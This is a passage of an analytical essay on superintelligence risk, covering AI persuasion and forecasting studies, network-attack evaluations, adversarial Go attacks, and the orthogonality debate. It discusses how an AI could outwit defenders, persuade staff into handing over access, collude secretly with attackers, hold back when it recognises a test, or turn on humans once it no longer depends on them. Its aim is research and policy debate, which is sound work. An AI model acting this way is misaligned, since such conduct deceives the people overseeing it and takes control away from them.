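The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the second view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that intelligence is the wrong property to study because "what is at stake is power", meaning the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate.

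Narayanan and Kapoor describe people losing control of AI in two steps. Growing capabilities give AI systems power, and that power then escapes human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but want to block the first step through audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and a rule that each system gets only the access it needs. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can block that step, so they concentrate on giving AI safe goals.

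Intelligence is one way of getting power, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's position. A system that can talk an administrator into handing over a password gains access that nobody meant to give it. Their position therefore also depends on their claim that AI won't become much better than people at such things. They think chess is unusual in rewarding very fast calculation, and that in many other areas, chance causes most of the remaining errors and people already perform about as well as anything could.

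Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

Others expected the opposite. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* recalls that people who extrapolate trends had long predicted that "AIs would beat the best human forecasters sometime in 2026 - 2027". AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will "enter a recursive self-improvement loop", and that the resulting models will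 make calculations about what AI can't do "moot". That period has not ended yet, but there is already evidence about persuasion and forecasting.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their randomly assigned persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the change in agreement compared with that group.

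| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of an earlier persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still beat them and every other human group. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

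Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

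Most of this lead seems to come from how much the AI wrote. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Accuracy seems to have mattered less than quantity, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing when a persuader made things up.

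These results count against the idea that humans are already near the limit of persuasion and that speed rarely matters. They don't refute the prediction, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. The fourth experiment came closer to refuting it by letting people give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 6.6 pence.

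Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of test. When an earlier evaluation measured whether a model could get people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, they pointed out that people often donate voluntarily. A gift of 21 pence is little evidence of whether an AI could talk a bank employee into an unauthorised transfer, so their prediction about self-interest remains largely untested.

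Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had also shrunk, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. This fading makes it harder to win lasting political support, although repeated conversations might make up for it. Fading would not help a company whose employee had already handed over a password.

Because the AI's advantage depended on long, fast messages, people can reduce it without becoming more persuasive themselves. For example, a company could require a second employee to approve large payments after a delay, which would give an AI fewer chances to use the same skill.

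### Forecasting

An agent that can foresee events better than its opponents can prepare for them earlier. A common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Even a perfect forecaster can't reach zero if events involve chance. For events with a true probability of 30%, the best possible expected score is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "irreducible error".

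Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the professional forecasters of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, 0.13 points ahead of someone who always says 50%, which gives them a score of about 0.12. Nobody knows how much of that score is due to pure chance, so we can't use this calculation to determine how much better an AI could do.

From January to April 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 forecasting questions, mostly about politics, business and technology. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the AI team did worse. The AI team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead may have been luck. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four earlier comparisons, in which the AI team scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. Individual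 professionals did better in the 2026 comparison than the team score suggests, since nine of the ten beat every AI system.

In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning system's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions concerned events no more than four months away. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, calls such placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

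A third comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems could no longer be statistically distinguished from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone. It also cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, so the model may have been copying other people's judgment. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it plans a new round with superforecasters.

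*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, "now-falsified" is premature, though "soon-to-be falsified" is defensible. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, and a statistical tie with a team of professionals is consistent with that. The trend favours their critics, since the AI team closed almost all of a 20-point gap in about a year.

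Equally accurate forecasters can also differ in speed. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company can produce a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. In a fast-moving conflict, a side that can make a thousand good forecasts a day has an advantage over one that can make only one a week.

However, tournament questions don't test the kind of forecasting a strategist needs most, which is predicting what would happen *if* it carried out each of the plans it is choosing between. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when researchers tested them about a year earlier. The experts it consulted thought that AI still trailed top superforecasters on these questions. Tournament questions also don't involve an opponent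 who guesses what the forecaster expects and changes plans in response.

### Attacks on computer networks

Breaking into a computer network is closer to a real conflict, because a successful attacker gains control of something. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

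The institute pointed out that the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. It said it could not tell from these results whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

A simple calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose that defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps and stopped the attack as soon as they noticed one. A success rate of 30% would fall to

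$$0.3 \times 0.95^{32} \approx 6\%.$$

The figures are only illustrative, but they show that the model's success rate depends heavily on something the test left out.

Real incidents provide some evidence about how AI performs against defended systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

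These incidents show that AI agents can get into other people's systems, which a simulation can't show. They are weaker evidence that agents can outwit people. An agent that leaves a misconfigured test may not have had to outwit anyone, because nobody had put up a barrier. The agents did get past Hugging Face's own security, but the company disclosed the attack within days, so they didn't stay hidden for long. An agent that kept its access while defenders were trying to remove it would be stronger evidence.

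### Chess without a knight

In all these tests, the AI's skill and its circumstances vary together. Chess can separate them, because a strong program can start with fewer pieces than its opponent. Such games can test how much missing material better play can make up for. By the usual count, a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

In January 2016 the chess engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, with a different handicap in each. It gave up a pawn in two of the games and a rook for a knight in another, and it gave Nakamura four free opening moves in the last. Komodo won the match 2½–1½. In 2020, however, it played a match without a knight and lost 5–1 to the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon.

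The Elo formula turns that score into a rough price for the knight. Smerdon took five-sixths of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 280. With equal pieces, Komodo would have led him by something like 900, although ratings for engines and people come from separate pools and are hard to compare. In this match, then, the knight was worth about

$$900 + 280 \approx 1{,}200 \text{ rating points.}$$

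Six games are too few for a precise figure, but the result is clear enough. With one extra piece, a human easily beat an engine that would almost always have won on equal terms.

Ordinary chess engines choose moves as if the opponent will play as well as they do, so an engine that starts a knight down evaluates its position as lost and has no good plan for recovering. More recently, developers have trained versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero specifically for games in which it starts with missing pieces. These versions avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated, which gives a human more chances to make mistakes. They have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, and in some fast games after starting without a rook. Starting without a queen, the engine can still beat many club players in fast games, but a grandmaster with plenty of time should win.

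The engine improved at exploiting the mistakes of a particular kind of opponent, while grandmasters did not become weaker and the value of a knight did not change. Exploiting an opponent's mistakes is closer to outwitting than perfect play is. An advantage in resources that is enough against today's AI may therefore not be enough against a later one. Thinking time is also a resource, and the human's extra pieces are worth more in slow games than in fast ones.

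Narayanan and Kapoor argue that games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence, and chess does differ from real conflict in important ways. A chess player sees the whole board and can't hide a piece, bribe the arbiter or buy another queen, while an AI in a real conflict might be able to deceive people and acquire more resources. People also have options that a chess player lacks, such as disconnecting their opponent. The chess results still show that neither superior skill nor greater resources always wins. Komodo lost badly without a knight, but Leela's handicap versions beat grandmasters who have an extra piece.

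### Opponents who look for weaknesses

Chess handicaps test an AI against opponents who play normally, while research on the board game Go has tested one against an opponent that searches for a particular weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their program learned what made KataGo lose by playing a huge number of games against a fixed version of it, and eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

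The attacking program was so bad at Go that amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo seemed not to detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones. People could learn the trick too. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without help from a computer during play.

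KataGo beats the best humans, the best humans beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. A single rating for each player can't describe these results, because KataGo would need a higher rating than itself. Ratings predict results well among opponents who play in normal ways, but they can fail when a player has prepared for one specific opponent.

KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), along with repeatedly training the program against new attackers and replacing its type of neural network. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The results show that repairing known failures left similar ones in place,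 even in a game with fixed rules and a program that was far superior on average. They describe programs from 2022 to 2024, so they don't show that an amateur could beat today's KataGo with the original trick.

The attack on KataGo gives people some hope in a conflict with a more intelligent AI. The AI's developers have copies of it and could search them for weaknesses beforehand, as the attacking program did. The search might take a lot of effort, though. The debaters in the persuasion experiments spent two sessions studying the AI that had beaten them and found nothing that let them match it, while the Go attacker had far more practice against a target that never changed. An AI that learned during the conflict would be harder to prepare for.

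People have exploitable weaknesses too. Fraudsters regularly deceive people who are more educated than they are, because they need only one story that works on one victim. An AI that talked to millions of people could test many approaches and keep the most successful. It might also find a weakness that many people share, just as the ring trick worked on several different Go programs. The side that is better on average can therefore still lose, and the side with more chances to study the other has an advantage that test scores don't measure.

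### A contest with alert defenders

None of this evidence measures whether greater intelligence wins conflicts with people. No one warned the participants in the persuasion experiments, the forecasting questions had no opponent, and the network simulation had no defenders. The most useful experiment would be a long contest between an AI and skilled people who know it is trying to defeat them and have the means to respond.

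Researchers could build an isolated copy of a large company's network, staffed by ordinary workers and a professional security team. An AI would have several months to reach a set goal, such as controlling the payment system for a week. Within agreed limits, it could attack software and deceive staff. The defenders could investigate, change the rules, cut off access and study a copy of the AI between attacks.

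The organisers would repeat the contest with different attackers and defenders:

| Attacker | Defenders without AI help | Defenders with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Provides a baseline | Shows how much AI helps defenders |
| AI with the same budget and access | Shows whether AI is the better attacker | Tests whether AI-assisted people can keep up |

The bottom-right cell matters most to Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't think AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people working with AI. The AI helper would have to be on the defenders' side, so a separate series could test a helper that secretly cooperates with the attacker.

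Such contests would be expensive, and a few successful defences would prove little. If the AI fails in all of $n$ independent contests, the highest success rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an AI lost all 20 contests against prepared defenders, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of winning would still be about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 contests without a win, and an AI that recognised the test might hold back. A few AI victories would be more informative, because they would show that an AI can beat prepared defenders.

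The organisers could also vary the defenders' budget. If doubling it sharply reduced the AI's success rate, that would support limiting AI's access to power and strengthening defences. If the AI kept winning as the defenders gained staff, time and tools, it would be much harder to argue that people can safely build a far more intelligent system as long as they control the resources.

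## Whether one meaning of intelligence supports the whole risk argument

The risk argument needs a claim about goals as well as a claim about ability, because an AI that could win every conflict with people would still be harmless if it never had a reason to start one. Both claims are about "intelligence", and if the word means something different in each, the argument fails, even if each claim is plausible by itself. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. An example is the argument that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. It fails because "light" means "not heavy" in the first premise and "pale" in the second.

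### The charge

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the standard argument of this mistake. They reconstruct it as two premises and a conclusion:

- Singularity claim: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
- Orthogonality thesis: how intelligent an AI is places no limit on what its goals could be.
- Conclusion: humanity faces an existential risk from such AI, here meaning a risk of extinction.

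Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". Their case has six steps:

1. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, which is the human kind but more of it. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them.
2. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given goal without examining the goal.
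3. An argument is valid only if its terms keep their meaning, so the two premises don't combine.
4. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis loses its support, because a mind that can revise its goals may not keep bad ones.
5. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim loses its support, because a system that never looks beyond its task is no threat to humanity.
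6. No single meaning therefore makes both premises true.

General intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but Müller and Cannon argue that this doesn't extend the orthogonality thesis to general intelligence as a whole, because the thesis would hold for only part of it. Similarly, skill at arithmetic may be compatible with any political opinion, but that doesn't show that a whole education is.

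The objection that no single meaning of intelligence supports the whole risk argument is strongest against definitions that require superiority in virtually all domains. Ethics is one of those domains, so the system would have to be better at moral reasoning than any human. Someone who expects it to kill everyone to make paper clips then has to explain why its moral reasoning wouldn't prevent this.

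Step 5 is the most controversial. Müller and Cannon point out that AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. Risk arguments usually involve a system that can reason about the wider world. In an example from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, a computer told to play the best possible chess concludes that it needs more computing power and a secure electricity supply. In Müller and Cannon's version, the computer might even decide that killing all humans is the safest way to reach its goal. They ask why a system capable of such reasoning would not also ask whether chess is worth it. They imagine an improved AlphaGo that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some goals are better than others", and call the line between such thoughts arbitrary.

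There is a less arbitrary line than Müller and Cannon suggest, between working out how to achieve a final goal and asking whether that goal is worth pursuing. Omohundro's chess computer only works out what would help it win, and it can do this for electricity as easily as for bishops. The same is true in Müller and Cannon's own example, which compares instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general who sees the whole battlefield and may give up a battle to win the war. When the general gives up a battle, she changes only an intermediate goal. She can consider every battle, supply line and alliance without asking whether her side deserves to win.

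### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He can hardly think of a mental ability that wouldn't serve some goal, so he proposes treating all intelligence as instrumental.

Müller and Cannon list four things that might keep a superintelligent agent from improving its goals. They find none of them plausible, because people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals. Häggström discusses each of the four.

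| Possible obstacle | Häggström's view |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | False, because a superintelligence has every mental ability that people have |
| It can reflect on them but doesn't | Uncertain, and may depend on its design |
| It reflects on them but never changes them | True except in special situations |
| It changes them but doesn't act on the new ones | Impossible, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve |

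His reason for the third answer is an instrumental aim called goal integrity. Suppose an AI's goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, and it considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paper clips each would produce. Switching would nearly always mean fewer paper clips, so it doesn't switch.

An AI might change its final goal in special situations. Häggström imagines an AI whose goal is to maximize paper clips, and a stronger AI that can read its goals. The stronger AI threatens to destroy it and every paper clip in reach unless it starts to care about ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paper clips if it does. The first AI changes its goal because doing so results in more paper clips. Bostrom gives less extreme examples, such as an agent that makes promise-keeping one of its final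 goals so that others will trust it in a deal.

Such cases limit the orthogonality thesis. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. In the weak version, each combination is possible in some environment. The paper-clip AI's change of goal is a counterexample only to the strong version. The risk argument doesn't need the strong version, but it needs more than the weak one, because the environments where a given combination is possible might be nothing like Earth.

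Häggström also answers the claim that the improved AlphaGo can't have certain thoughts. He argues that greater intelligence makes some beliefs harder to arrive at because they are false, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. The belief that keeping a promise is always better than breaking it is also false if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go". But that reading of "better" assumes much of what is in dispute, as a reader who believes in objective values would complain. His other answer, which is more convincing, is that the AI could fully understand what people mean by "wrong", agree that killing everyone is wrong in that sense, and carry on because it cares only about Go.

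The reply's main weakness is that it assumes the AI has a fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paper-clip maker couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that an AI which switched for that reason had never really had paper clips as its final goal, but later admitted that this answer is slightly circular. People don't seem to work this way. Häggström thinks they change their aims because they don't clearly know what they want, and a machine trained on human writing might share some of that confusion. But a confused machine's goals could drift in any direction, so this gives little reason to expect them to improve.

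### The argument restated in terms of outwitting

The outwitting criterion allows a version of the argument without the word "intelligence". To avoid assuming a hostile motive, this version uses only the "able" half of Fox's phrase:

1. People may build an AI that is able to achieve its goals even while people are trying to stop it.
2. An AI with that ability could have goals that conflict with people's.
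3. People may therefore build an AI that overcomes them in pursuit of such goals.

Both premises rely on the same instrumental ability, which is to predict what people will do, plan around them and carry out the plan. The AI would probably have to know a lot about morality, since it couldn't deceive or recruit people without predicting what they would find outrageous. But it could use that knowledge to manipulate people, as a fraudster exploits a victim's sense of duty.

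This version therefore avoids the charge of equivocation, but Müller and Cannon could still raise the doubt behind it, that any system flexible enough to defeat humanity would also be flexible enough to question its goals. That would make the second premise false, or at least unlikely. However, it is a claim about how minds work, so it needs its own evidence and can't be established by pointing out an ambiguity.

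Müller and Cannon also concede more than their conclusion suggests. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly, though they don't call it superintelligence. They add that they may have made a mistake, and that the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

Removing the ambiguity also doesn't establish how likely a conflict is, because the second premise is only that bad goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that confusing possibility with likelihood may lead people to give work on AI too high a priority.

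### Would a wise mind be good?

Some definitions of superintelligence include more than instrumental skill. Bostrom's 1998 definition lists "general wisdom" among the fields in which a superintelligence far exceeds us. Wisdom seems to include knowing what is worth wanting, since we wouldn't normally call someone wise if he wanted only paper clips, however brilliant he was at getting them.

The view that a wise enough machine would be good rests on three claims, which Häggström sets out:

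- Moral realism: some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
- Cognitivism, in the strong form needed here: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which claims are true.
- Internalism, also in a strong form: any such agent that knows what is right will do it.

Each has some support. Mathematicians who disagree about a proof usually end up agreeing, and moral knowledge might work similarly. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. It is also odd to say "I know this is monstrous" and feel no reluctance. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will happen on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. If his preference is irrational, then goals can be irrational as well as means, and a better reasoner would presumably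 have fewer irrational goals.

The philosopher Peter Railton grounds the view in how minds learn. An intelligent system has to notice which features of a situation matter as evidence, and a moral one has to notice which matter ethically. Railton suggested in 2020 that these abilities may have a common basis. If so, engineers might not be able to remove the moral ability without badly damaging the system's general problem-solving. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that decision theory simply assumes that what an agent knows is separate from what it values, and calls the paper-clip scenario highly unrealistic for that reason.

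Bostrom replies that the orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, by which he means instrumental rationality. Parfit's man may be irrational but still be an excellent planner. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to understand them fully. An agent might also have desires that override its moral beliefs, as people do when they break a promise they know they should keep.

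*The domain of orthogonality* argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows. Who is right depends on whether a superb planner could avoid learning those truths. A planner that knew everything presumably couldn't, but one that knew only what it needed to defeat people might. The dispute therefore matters less for the outwitting criterion than for definitions that require superiority in every domain.

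Railton's suggestion is harder to answer, because it concerns the systems that people are likely to build and not every possible one. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, rejects both the idea that moral reasoning and intelligence depend on each other and the argument from realism and internalism. He also thinks the orthogonality thesis would probably hold for a superintelligence built with methods like today's, especially reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns reward. Once such a system had goals that were bad for humanity, Dung would expect it to keep them however good its moral judgement was. These positive reasons are tentative, as he says, because nobody has built such a system to test them.

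Häggström is sceptical that all three claims hold together, but he doesn't rule it out. If $t$ is the probability that they do, the overall risk is

$$P = (1-t)\,r + t\,s,$$

where $r$ is the risk of catastrophe if they don't hold and $s$ is the risk if they do. With invented values of $t = 0.4$, $r = 0.2$ and $s = 0.05$, the risk is 14%. The possibility that wisdom brings goodness lowers the estimate, but it would have to be close to a certainty to make the risk negligible.

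### Benevolence as a strategy

A machine might also treat people well because doing so serves its goals. Fox and Shulman's 2010 paper "Superintelligence does not imply benevolence" covers benevolence both as a means and for its own sake. *Benevolence*, a wiki page that Fox helped to write, summarises the argument. People cooperate because they expect favours in return, want a good reputation or fear punishment. These incentives work between parties of roughly equal power, but an AI far more intelligent than people would have little to gain or fear from them. People sometimes come to value kindness for its own sake, but according to the page, such a change is unlikely in a powerful AI because of goal integrity.

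Bostrom adds that an AI can suddenly stop helping people if it helps them only as a means to another goal. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi may serve people well for years while it depends on them, then turn against them as soon as it expects to calculate more digits without them.

In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), the writer Lincoln Cannon accepted the conclusion of a paper he had heard Fox present, but doubted several of its arguments. Fox had used people's treatment of horses to show how little the strong need to care about the weak, and Cannon answered that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. The movement is fair evidence that power and concern can grow together, but it came long after people had gained power over animals, and people might not survive a similar delay before a superintelligence came to care about them. Cannon also asks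 whether a mind too inflexible to revise its goals would count as a superintelligence. The word can be defined to exclude such a mind, but if the mind could still defeat everyone, the definition would not make it less dangerous.

### Safe by definition

Suppose two systems are equally good at planning, persuasion and hacking, and either could overcome every government on Earth. One cares about people and the other about paper clips. If "superintelligence" means a mind that is both far more capable than ours and good, only the first is a superintelligence, and "superintelligence is safe" is true by definition. The paper-clip system is as dangerous as before, but people who wanted to warn about it would need a new word for it, and the whole debate would start again with that word.

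A definition that requires a superintelligence to be good also fails in practice. To decide whether a system is superintelligent, an evaluator would first have to establish whether it is good. That is the question safety researchers most want to answer and find hardest. Bostrom's "general wisdom" avoids this problem if it means sound judgement about what will work. His 2012 paper suggests that he wouldn't want it to mean more, since he warns against assuming that a superintelligence will have the values people associate with wisdom, such as humility and concern for others.

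Even a morally good superintelligence might not be safe for humans. Häggström describes a possibility from Bostrom's 2014 book in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Humans would not survive, because their brains produce pleasure too inefficiently. Bostrom suggests a compromise that leaves people the Milky Way and gives up nearly everything else to maximising pleasure. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, imagines a superintelligence with a godlike ability to take others' perspectives, and doubts that it would want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to go on existing. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful, but concludes only that objective moral truths would give humans and AI "a decent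 chance" of agreeing on values.

Qualities that people admire in one another may be dangerous in a machine. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) mentions a strong sense of identity, the pursuit of excellence and refusal to accept interference without a legitimate reason. These qualities would make a very capable AI more independent and increase its potential to control people. It might still let people flourish, perhaps within areas it considered suitable for them. Calling an AI "good" therefore guarantees human safety only if "good" means good for humans, and defining it that way assumes even more of the conclusion.

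### What tests of AI models could show

Tests of AI models could provide a little evidence on whether good conduct comes with capability. For example, a company might find that its most capable model does not reliably stay within the limits its developers set, and decide not to release it.

That result would count against the hope that making models more capable will also make them behave well, but it would be very weak evidence about the orthogonality thesis. Staying within set limits is obedience, and a morally excellent agent might sometimes disobey. A model can also exceed its limits through carelessness, without any goal that conflicts with people's. And the claim that wisdom brings goodness concerns minds that understand far more than we do, so its defenders could say that the model hadn't reached that level. Sceptics could likewise dismiss a perfectly behaved model as one that had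 learned to pass its tests.

Testing a series of models would be more informative than testing one. Researchers could train systems of increasing ability in the same way and give them the same slightly harmful goal. If the more capable systems abandoned the goal more often, that would support Railton, and if they pursued it more effectively, that would support Bostrom. Neither result would show what happens far above the human level, where the trend might change.

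## Definitions in law and policy

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition, but "all humans" sets a higher standard than "humans", because the AI would have to beat the best specialist at almost every cognitive task.

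The wording works well for a public statement because people could sign it without agreeing on what would make such a machine dangerous. The signers ranged from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser. The same wording would be hard to use as a law. For example, a company could legally build System B because it scores zero in cooking and singing. A prosecutor would also have to compare the machine with the best person in the world at each task.

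### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced plans for a law banning superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban. He introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in the Senate on 23 September, and Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day.

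The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve them.

Under a bill sponsored by Sanders and Casar, a system counts as superintelligence if it meets either a cognitive test, which compares its performance with humans', or a disempowerment test, which concerns what it could do to humanity. The sponsors have described these tests in two ways, in a one-page summary released before they introduced the bill (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*) and in a press release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces.

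| | One-page summary | Press release |
|---|---|---|
| Performance compared with humans | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| Range | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that people could easily modify to meet the cognitive test | Included | Not mentioned |
| Disempowerment test | Able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to "destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government |

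News reports on the bill describe superintelligence in terms closer to the press release than to the summary. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes AI that surpasses people "across most fields". The difference from the summary could determine whether the ban covers products already on sale.

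### Which systems the cognitive test catches

The summary's wording is nearly a definition of AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced his plans, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does qualify, Astra would be an illegal superintelligence under the summary's wording. Under the press release's wording, if Astra matched people but did not surpass them, it would be legal unless it met the disempowerment test.

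Both versions leave open which humans to compare the system with. *Levels of AGI* rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human at most cognitive tasks. If the comparison is with an unskilled human, the summary's wording covers that system, and the press release's might too.

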